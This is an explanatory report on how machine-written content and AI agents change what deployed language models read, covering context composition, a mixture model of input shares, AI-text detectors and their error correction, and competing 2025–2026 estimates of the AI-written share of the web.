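# How AI-generated content and AI counterparts change what deployed models encounter

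## What does a deployed model take in, and how can that change?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and produces text that is likely to follow it. Companies use these models to build chatbots, search assistants and programming tools. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and then releases it. The released, or deployed, model stays the same until the developer updates or replaces it, but its inputs change in the meantime. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing part of the web pages, documents and code that other models later take in. AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions over several steps, such as browsing a site or running code, have also begun to send messages and requests that used to come mostly from people.

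Both changes occur while the model's weights stay the same. Its developer tested it on a particular mix of inputs, and it is an open question how far the results carry over to another mix.

### Fixed weights and the context window

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts these weights, but they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model that reads a thousand web pages on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday. If its answers reflect a particular user, file or conversation, that is because software included the relevant text in its input.

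That text is the context, and the context window is the limit on its length. Engineers measure both in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, a study of how programming agents cope with long contexts, ran models with windows of 122,000, 256,000 and one million tokens. They also write out what fills the window. At the start it holds a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the product) and the user's request. In each turn the model then produces some reasoning and an action, the software carries out the action, and the result, which they call an observation, joins the context. At turn *t* the model therefore reads:

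system prompt, user request, (reasoning 1, action 1, observation 1), …, (reasoning *t*−1, action *t*−1, observation *t*−1)

The weights store nothing from one call to the next, so the software must resend the whole sequence each time. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a comparison of tool designs for coding agents, therefore counts input by adding up the task and the accumulated history over every call. A file that an agent opens in turn 2 of a 30-turn session appears in the model's input 28 times, unless the software trims it.

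Model collapse is a better-known worry, but it arises in training and affects later models, whereas this section concerns deployed models, whose weights are fixed. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes how models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before. Rare content tends to drop out of the generated text first, so the next model never sees it, and the errors build up. A developer could avoid collapse by keeping all machine-written text out of the training data and still release a model that encounters machine-written pages when it searches the web.

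### The channels through which inputs arrive

What ends up in the context comes by several routes:

- Messages from the user, who may type them or paste them from somewhere else, including from another chatbot.
- Documents that the user uploads, such as reports, contracts or essays.
- Retrieved pages. Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or from a company's own files, and placing them in the context before the model answers.
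- Code repositories, which hold the files of a software project along with their comments and documentation.
- Tool outputs, meaning whatever comes back when the model runs a command, a database query or a test.
- Messages from other AI agents. These may be helpers to which the model has delegated part of a task, or a stranger's agent that is bargaining on its owner's behalf.

The context also contains the model's own earlier output, as the sequence above shows, and instructions from the maker of the product. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much the makers add. They installed 1,886 releases of five coding agents, gave each the same five-word placeholder prompt in an empty folder, and intercepted the first request to the main model. Each request contained instructions, facts about the working environment, and definitions of the tools that the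 model could call. In one Claude Code request they reproduce, the user's sentence makes up 0.03% of the total. Real users would type more, so their share would be larger, but probably still less than half. The added material also changes from release to release, sometimes while the model stays the same. Paixão and colleagues cite a study of 35 releases of one agent, Qwen Code, in which token use per task rose by about 70% with the model held fixed.

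After the first request, tool outputs become the largest part of what an agent takes in. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that tool observations made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a research system that repairs software. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that reading files and code accounted for 76.1% of the tokens used by a small agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a standard set of repair tasks. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in sessions with real users on newer systems, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool observations also took up the largest part of the context and kept growing as the session went on. The two percentages come from programming, and a chatbot conversation about a recipe has a very different mix of inputs.

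These proportions depend heavily on engineering choices. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that a single long test run can put 30,000 tokens into the context, and that a summarizing step cut this to under 100 in most cases. Some of these choices change who wrote the text as well as how much there is. To keep a long session within the context window, agents commonly have a language model summarize the older turns and replace them with the summary, a method Lindenbauer and colleagues tested. This replaces observations written by people or ordinary programs with model-written text, even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

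### The input distribution as a mixture

The input distribution is the mix of inputs that a deployed model receives over a period, with how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a change in that mix between the time of training or testing and the time of use. For the present purpose it helps to write the distribution as a mixture. Let *c* stand for a channel, and let *x* stand for a piece of input:

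P(x) = Σ w(c) · [ s(c) · M(x | c) + (1 − s(c)) · H(x | c) ]

The sum runs over all channels. The weight w(c) is the fraction of the model's input, in tokens, that arrives through channel *c*, and the weights add up to 1. Within the channel, s(c) is the machine-written share, M describes what the machine-written text looks like, and H describes the human-written text. The machine-written share of everything the model reads is then

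S = Σ w(c) · s(c)

Dividing text into human-written and machine-written is a simplification. "Machine-written" here means generated by a language model, but some text, such as a compiler's error message, comes from neither a person nor a language model. Such text belongs in the 1 − s part below, since it looked much the same before language models existed.

The formula shows where change can enter. If people publish more machine-written pages, s rises in the retrieval channel and S rises with it. If the same model moves from a chat window to an agent that works through repositories, the weights change, and S can move a long way even though nobody has published anything new. S can also stay constant while the distribution shifts, because newer models write differently from older ones and M changes. (H can drift too, for instance when people learn to phrase their requests differently, but that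 is a separate matter.)

M shows some signs of change. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It included a count of words that models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the rate of these words fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000, while the rate of em dashes, which are also common in AI writing, rose from 8.6 to 11.2. The share of pages with signs of AI authorship rose over the same period. Newer models may have lost some of the old habits and kept others, but writers deleting the best-known words before publishing would produce the same pattern.

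A second sign comes from detectors, the programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-written. Many are trained models with fixed weights, so they face the same problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and allowed the detectors' error rates to shift once after 2021. Without that shift, their statistical model fitted the data much worse and estimated that 27.7% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 23.6% in their preferred version. The difference illustrates how much an estimate can depend on assuming that a fixed program performs the same on new inputs as on old ones. The result does not isolate the effect of newer generators, because real web pages also differ from the benchmark texts used to calibrate the detectors.

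### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a coding assistant first as a chat window where programmers type questions, and later as an agent that opens files and runs tests by itself. Both versions use the same model. The numbers in this table are invented and exclude the maker's instructions and the model's own earlier output.

| Channel (invented numbers) | Weight, chat window | Weight, agent | Machine-written share |
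|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Repository files | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Tool outputs | 10% | 40% | 25% |

In the chat window, S = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.12. For the agent, S = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.255. The machine-written share of the model's input more than doubles, from 12% to 25.5%, even though the share within each channel is the same.

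If programmers use models more over the next year, and the shares within the channels rise to 10%, 50% and 40%, then S with the agent's weights becomes 42%. How much of the total rise of 30 percentage points came from the new weights and how much from the new shares depends on which change one applies first, and a standard fix is to average the two orders. Multiplying each channel's change in share by its average weight and summing gives 12.75 points from the new shares. Multiplying each channel's change in weight by its average share and summing gives the other 17.25 points, from the new weights. In this invented case, the move from chat to agent contributed more to the rise than a year of additional machine writing.

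Visokay and colleagues apply the same decomposition to the web, with groups of sites in place of channels, and find a quite different balance. They estimate that the machine-written share of pages rose by 21.7 points between December 2021 and August 2026. The two groups with the fewest important links pointing to them account for 17.1 of those points. Of these, 15.7 came from a rising share within the groups and only 1.4 from the groups becoming a larger part of the web. So web statistics mostly track s. The weights may well matter more for any particular product, and surveys of the web won't measure them.

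### Stock, flow and exposure share

Even for a single channel such as web pages, "the machine-written share" can mean different things. The stock share is the machine-written share of everything available at a given date. The flow share is the machine-written share of what was published in a given period. The exposure share is the machine-written share of what a model reads, which is S in the notation above.

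Bestvater and colleagues estimate the stock share and the flow share for the English-language web. In their July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, compared with 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. The stock share is lower because much of the web predates the technology. The two figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT and the detector flags about 1% of older pages, as it did for pages from 2021 and 2022. The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of pages and, as Pew Research Center notes in its account of the method, are not a random subset. It also pools more than three years of publishing during which the share was climbing, so the flow share for July 2026 alone was probably higher.

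How much machine-written text a reader encounters depends on which sites they visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a measure of how central a site is in the web's network of links. It can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site. Over the whole study period, the most central sites held 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of the PageRank, while the least central held 38.0% of pages and 21.3% of the PageRank. In August 2026, the estimated machine-written share was 11.6% for the most central sites and 27.5% for the least central. Weighting by PageRank instead of page count therefore lowers the overall share from 24% to somewhere between 16% and 21%, according to a rough calculation from the published group figures.

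The pages a model reads through a search tool depend on the request, so its exposure to machine-written text could be higher or lower than the stock share. A request for reviews of a new phone leads it to recent pages, where the flow share is the better guide. A question about federal benefits may lead it to .gov sites, where Visokay and colleagues estimate a machine-written share of 5.8%. Page length also matters, because a model takes in tokens, not pages. The same researchers estimate a share of 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for pages under 150 words, assuming detectors catch machine text equally well at every length. If that assumption holds, machines wrote a larger share of the web's words than of its pages.

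## How is the machine-written share of text measured?

Web pages and documents rarely carry a reliable record of who wrote them, so researchers have to estimate the machine-written share. Most run a detector on each text in a sample, count how many it flags, and correct the count for the detector's errors. Others infer the share from how often certain words occur in the whole collection. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how people and language models write, and their writing changes over time.

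### Detectors that score single texts

To build a supervised classifier, a developer collects texts of known origin and trains a neural network until its scores separate the human texts from the machine-written ones. The user then picks a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it. Open Pangram, the main detector in the web study by Visokay and colleagues, is a supervised classifier. Pangram Labs, which also sells a commercial detector, built it by fine-tuning a small language model on human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. For English pages, Visokay and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the human texts in a test set.

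A classifier trained on edited texts can also score a text on a scale from human-written to AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and anything higher as AI-generated. The share of text that counts as machine-written therefore depends partly on the choice of cutoffs.

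Binoculars, a perplexity-ratio detector, needs no labelled examples. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, built it from two ready-made language models. It starts from log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens,

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, since a language model writes by choosing tokens that it rates as likely.

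Perplexity alone fails to identify machine-written text when the prompt was odd. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had higher perplexity than the average for either human-written or machine-written text, because the detector scores the strange words without the prompt that made them likely.

Binoculars therefore divides by a baseline. At every position, it takes one model's probabilities for all possible next tokens and calculates how well a closely related model predicts them:

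log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) · log p₂(v)

The variable v runs over the whole vocabulary. Cross-perplexity is high when the preceding words allow many continuations, regardless of which word actually follows. The score is the ratio log PPL / log X-PPL, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars classified it correctly. In 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that the method caught over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models while flagging 0.01% of human texts, but tests from 2026 give much worse results.

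### Shares from word frequencies

Some words are far more common in text that a model has worked on. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times as often. People use these words too, so one occurrence is weak evidence about a single document, but a word's frequency across thousands of documents can help estimate the share that a model has worked on.

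Liang, Izzo and colleagues used this idea in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. Let h be the share of human texts that contain a given word, a the share of machine-written texts that contain it, and f the share observed in the collection. If a fraction α of the collection is machine-written, then

f = (1 − α) · h + α · a, and so α = (f − h) / (a − h)

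Researchers estimate h, the share of human texts that contain a given word, from texts written before ChatGPT. They estimate a, the same share for machine-written texts, from texts they have a model write. Suppose "notably" appears in 2% of human texts, 22% of machine-written texts and 5% of the collection (invented numbers). The machine-written share of the collection, α, is then (5% − 2%) / (22% − 2%) = 15%. Liang and colleagues use many words and choose the α that makes the observed pattern most probable.

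The excess-vocabulary method needs no machine-written samples. *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications Through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) extends a word's trend from the years before ChatGPT to estimate the frequency it would probably have had without LLMs. The observed frequency minus this projection, f − h, is a lower bound on the machine-written share, because many machine-written texts don't contain the word. In the example above, the excess is 3 points, while the actual share is 15%. Counting texts that contain any word from a longer list brings the bound closer to the actual share.

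### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true machine-written share, the flagged share q consists of the machine-written texts that the detector catches plus the human texts that it flags by mistake:

q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

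Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates p, the machine-written share of a collection, from the share a detector flags and the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% flags 10% of a collection. Then p = (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15%. In a collection of 1,000 texts, roughly 153 would be machine-written. The detector would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 8 of the 847 human-written texts, for a total of 100 flags.

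The word-frequency formula is the same equation with different symbols. Looking for "notably" is equivalent to using a detector with 22% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

The corrected share can move a long way when the assumed error rates change. In each row of this table the detector flags 10% of texts:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 11.4% |
| 60% | 99% | 15.3% |
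| 40% | 99% | 23.1% |
| 60% | 95% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the detector would flag 10% of a collection with no machine-written text. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about the machine-written share.

A detector's error rate can be low enough for estimating a share but too high for judging individual texts. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-written prose, He and Govindan (2026) give the example of a web where 5% of sites are of this kind and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the detector misses nothing, among 1,000 sites it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the other 950. The raw share is then about 6%, only a point too high, but about one flag in six is wrong. Visokay and colleagues mention a case from October 2026 in which the Caine Prize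 for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organizers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote.

### Where the error rates come from

The formula is only as good as the error rates that go into it, and those depend on the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues measure false positives on the web itself. They take 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before January 2022, when very little web text came from language models, and treat every flag as a mistake. The two detectors turn out to have different weaknesses:

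| English-only pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. That rate is well above the 1% the researchers had set the threshold to produce, so a correction based on clean benchmark prose would have been misleading. The false flags also cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger the detector.

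Some of those flagged pages could in principle be early machine-written text. To check, the researchers ran the commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large sample of recent web pages with known authorship. Visokay and colleagues instead use collections of texts of known origin, and exclude any collection that overlaps with a detector's training data. Including the overlapping collections would have raised Open Pangram's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated machine-written share by roughly a fifth. Even among the remaining collections, Open Pangram caught anywhere from 66% to 100% of English text with any AI involvement.

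A statistical model then estimates the error rates and the machine-written shares together. It groups pages by language, length, type of site and position in the web's link network. Specificity can differ across all of these, but sensitivity can differ only by detector and between English and non-English text. Fitting the model produces 8,000 plausible sets of error rates and corresponding shares. The published range covers the middle 95% of those shares, which is 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026.

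That narrow range assumes that the model's structure is correct. The result also depends mostly on Open Pangram, although the two detectors can in principle check each other. Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the latest snapshots, and according to the fitted model, it performs close to chance on old web pages.

The model also appears to use a high sensitivity for Open Pangram on English, meaning that the detector catches most machine-written text. For some groups of pages, the fitted sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.97, which requires a sensitivity of at least 97%. After the model's one-time adjustment for the period since 2022, the sensitivity is still around 93%. On RAID, a benchmark largely made up of text from 2023-era models, Open Pangram caught 72%. The higher figure could be right, since Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific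 texts that people had co-written with current models. But if 72% were right for web pages, a rough calculation with the correction formula would put the machine-written share of English-only pages at about 43% instead of 33%.

### Pooling the pages of a site

He and Govindan reduce errors by classifying whole websites. They keep only pages with at least 200 tokens of English prose, and drop pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. They then run Binoculars on 15 pages per site and summarize the scores by every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier uses these nine numbers to classify the site as mostly machine-written or not.

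The researchers trained and tested the method on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had rewritten the main text from a short description. They repeated the test 30 times with different random splits and reported the error rate that 90% of the trials did not exceed. With one page per site, the method wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of machine-written ones. With 15 pages per site, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The method missed 2.2% of sites from one commercial AI website builder and 2.6% from another, neither of which was in the training data.

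Pooling a site's pages works because many mistakes on single pages cancel out. The detector Binoculars, with a single threshold, recognized 87% of the pages on machine-written sites. If its errors were independent from page to page, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss only about 0.02% of such sites. The method actually missed 1.5%. That figure comes from a different decision rule, but it suggests that the detector's errors tend to cluster on the same sites. One of the human-written sites that the method wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which language models predict well because their training data often include it.

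Labeling whole sites is more accurate but answers a narrower question. A site where people wrote half the pages doesn't count as machine-written, and a site with fewer than 15 suitable pages gets no label. After filtering, 117,069 of the nearly 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan had sampled from Common Crawl remained. This method measures a share of sites, while Visokay and colleagues measure a share of pages, and neither converts directly into a share of tokens.

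### Newer models and the best current detectors

Pooling can't help when a detector misses a model's writing altogether. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and their method identified none of them. The median page scored 0.97 on Binoculars, compared with 0.86 for the Wix sites they made in 2025. They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and 86% of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. For MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, it missed between 0% and 29%.

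Such misses bias an estimate downward, and the bias grows as writers switch to newer models, so machine writing can appear to level off or decline when its real share is still rising. He and Govindan treat their counts as lower bounds for this reason.

The commercial Pangram detector performs much better. It made no mistakes on 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a finance paper that uses Pangram on analysts' reports, cites an audit in which it was the only detector to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Pangram's main drawback for web-scale research is its price. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

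Pangram's accuracy still varies with the material. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, version 4's overlap with Open Pangram implies that it caught about 87% of the machine-written texts in RAID. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical writing, reports that Pangram 4's own labels caught only 32.4% of machine-written proofs on text extracted from PDFs. Proofs full of symbols differ greatly from ordinary web prose, so this result is weak evidence of Pangram's accuracy on blogs, but it matters for anyone measuring scientific papers.

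Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include two of Pangram's developers, compared an older version of Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. The researchers had chosen the articles so that Pangram flagged exactly half. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of them. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that only Pangram flagged and 10 were articles that only GPTZero flagged. The machine-written share of the same articles was therefore 50% according to Pangram and 40.2% according to GPTZero.

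### Mixed authorship

Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a model, and for these the machine-written share depends on how "machine-written" is defined. In the set of co-written essays and scientific texts, a model produced 77% of the tokens in the median text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters machine-written. Among texts that were less than one-quarter machine-written, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter.

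Binoculars will therefore give too low a figure for a study that counts any AI involvement. Counting every word on the pages Pangram flags will overstate the share of words written by a model. This overstatement matters for measuring a model's input, because the exposure share is a share of tokens.

Scoring smaller pieces of text helps measure how much of a document is machine-written. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) splits each book into chapters, which Pangram divides into short windows, and reports the percentage of windows labeled as anything other than human-written. Books with up to 25% count as lightly AI-written, and those above 25% as substantially so. *MixDetect* (2026) scores single words and multiplies how much of the text was edited by how intense the editing was. A light polish of an entire essay and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can have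 the same product, so a single score per document can hide the difference.

### Short and non-English text

Detectors are less accurate on short texts. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens but 20% of those of 128 tokens. These misses lower the flagged share, but Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars also has a higher false-positive rate on short pages, which raises it. The net bias therefore depends on how much of the text is machine-written. Most studies leave short texts out. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) drops samples under 70 tokens, and Visokay and colleagues drop unreadable pages and those with under 500 characters of main text, which together make up 42% of what Common Crawl captured. Their figures therefore can't be extended to standalone comments, reviews and social media posts.

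In languages other than English, the raw counts are too low. Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of the machine-written texts in a multilingual benchmark, while Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the same texts. The correction compensates for this, but dividing by such a low sensitivity also magnifies any error in the sensitivity estimate. When Visokay and colleagues varied their assumptions, the estimate for English-only pages stayed between 32.2% and 33.6%, but the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. The benchmark has no French, Spanish or Japanese, and its machine-written texts come from 2023-era models.

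Detectors inflate the estimate when they mistake non-native speakers' English for machine-written text. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Detectors have improved since then, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* lists a lower false-positive rate on non-native English among the changes in Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026.

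### People who write like chatbots

People may also pick up wording from the machine-written text they read. If they do, human writing drifts toward the patterns that detectors and word counts rely on, and estimates are too high. In the earlier example with "notably", suppose human use of the word has risen from 2% to 3% of texts. The true machine-written share is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.22 − 0.03), or about 10.5%, but a researcher who still uses the old figure for human texts will report 15%. For the same reason, the excess-vocabulary method no longer guarantees a lower bound.

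This problem can't show up in pre-2022 pages, because people wrote them before they had chatbots to learn from. Visokay and colleagues partly allow for it by letting specificity change once, after 2021. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let it keep changing from one snapshot to the next. In that version, a growing number of false positives accounted for part of the recent rise in flags, and the estimated machine-written share at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how fast specificity could change. Both versions fitted the pilot data about equally well. The researchers chose the single change and describe the final level as conditional on that choice.

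A large sample of recent texts by people who certainly used no AI would help estimate a detector's false-positive rate. The essay collection that Visokay and colleagues used for co-written text contains only 95 such texts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

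## How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from 10% to 74%, and Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* treats several of them as competing figures. Most of them measure different things. They differ in whether they sample the whole web or only new material, whether they count pages or whole sites, and whether "machine-written" means containing any AI text or almost nothing else. Two of the estimates do conflict, because they apply the same detector to English pages from the same archive but arrive at 10% and 33%.

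### All pages, old and new

Visokay and colleagues estimate the machine-written share of existing web pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken from January 2019 to August 2026. They count a page as machine-written if a model generated or edited its text. Their sample contains 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. A simple random sample would include few pages from the best-connected sites, so they divided each snapshot's domains into six groups by PageRank. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top group and a random selection from the others, then drew random pages from each chosen domain. To represent the web as a whole, they weighted each kind of page by how many the snapshot holds.

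The estimated machine-written share for August 2026 is about 24%. The share rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay and colleagues describe the share before 2022 as near zero, although their figures imply about 1.9% for December 2021. Most of that 1.9% is probably leftover error, because the commercial Pangram detector found almost no machine-written text on pages from that period.

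English pages have a much higher share than others, and the gap is growing:

| Language of page | Growth per year, Feb 2023 – Jan 2025 | Growth per year, Jan 2025 – Aug 2026 | Share in Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6.7 points | 10.8 points | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 2.7 points | 9.2 points | 20.2% |
| No English | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | 17.0% |

The language gap barely changes when the researchers give each group the same mix of page lengths, domain types and centrality levels. The middle row is harder to interpret because Common Crawl's language labels can reflect menus and footers as well as the main text. A German article with an English menu, for example, may count as bilingual.

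Domain type makes an even larger difference. The estimated share is 29.5% for .com pages, 20.4% for .net, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Part of the gap arises because .com pages are more often in English, but giving every domain type the same mix of language, length and centrality only narrows the difference between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. That adjusted figure relies heavily on the statistical model, because .gov has no pages for most of the combinations in that mix.

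The least central sites also have the highest share of machine-written text. The two least central of the six groups contain 99% of domains, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. These two groups account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of pages. With the mix of groups held constant, the share of machine-written text rose by 24 points in these two groups and by 16 points in the rest of the web. Machine-written text has therefore spread widely among well-connected sites too.

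Commercial motives probably explain some of this pattern. To sort websites by their likely purpose, He and Govindan used a language model and signs such as advertisements and affiliate links. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics, while personal and organizational sites were rarely machine-written. A few owners produce text on a very large scale. One advertising account is linked to 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life, with over 290,000 posts between them. Each site credits all its articles to a single invented author.

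Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center find the same ranking of domain types but much lower rates. In their 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is based on 669 pages, about five of which were flagged. Their July 2026 estimate for English pages of all kinds was 10%.

### New pages, articles and sites

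Several other studies estimate the share of new web content that is machine-written. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages. They ran version 3 of the commercial Pangram detector on one English page from each site. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites had AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

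According to the abstract quoted in FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), they also found evidence that more machine-written text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no statistically significant evidence that it reduces factual accuracy or variety of style.

Bestvater and colleagues' figure for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release is also 35%, and they cite the match with Dolezal and colleagues' figure as support. Their figure combines more than three years of publishing, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' is for mid-2025. If both samples represented the same kind of page, the combined figure would probably differ from the one for a single date, so the exact agreement is partly a coincidence.

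*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the search-marketing agency Graphite, gives a higher share, about half, for new articles. For an earlier version of the study, described in Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, Graphite took random addresses from Common Crawl, kept pages that had a publication date and that a classifier labeled as articles or lists, and ran a commercial AI detector called Surfer on them. In the 2026 version, which covers English articles, the share that was mostly AI-generated reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. It then stayed almost flat, at 50.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

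Graphite suggests that the growth stopped because publishers noticed that machine-written articles do poorly in search results. That may be right, but it is also advice about the service Graphite sells, and we can't infer publishers' reasons from the share of machine-written articles alone.

The highest estimate comes from Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. Its 2025 study, cited by He and Govindan, found AI content on 74% of 900,000 new pages. This figure counts any page with some AI content, so it can't be compared directly with Graphite's share of articles that are mostly AI-generated.

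He and Govindan set a much stricter standard, counting only sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. They grouped sites by the earliest archive date among the pages they sampled, as a rough guide to when each site began. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% for sites from the second half of 2022 to 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for those from January to July 2026. Because of the grouping, the last figure is closer to a share of new sites than of all existing sites, although their abstract describes it as the share of sites archived in that period. Over their whole sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%.

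| Study | Stock or flow | What it counts | Detector | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock | Pages in all languages with some AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with error correction | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock | The same, English-only pages | Same | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock | English pages with significant signs of AI writing or editing | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 10% |
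| Bestvater and colleagues | Flow, pooled since ChatGPT | The same, pages with a publication date | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow | New English sites, one page from each | Pangram 3 | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | Flow | New English articles that are mostly AI-generated | Average detector score | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Ahrefs | Flow | New pages with any AI content | Proprietary | 2025 | 74% |
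| He and Govindan | Close to flow | New English sites with mostly machine-written prose | Binoculars | January–July 2026 | 21% |

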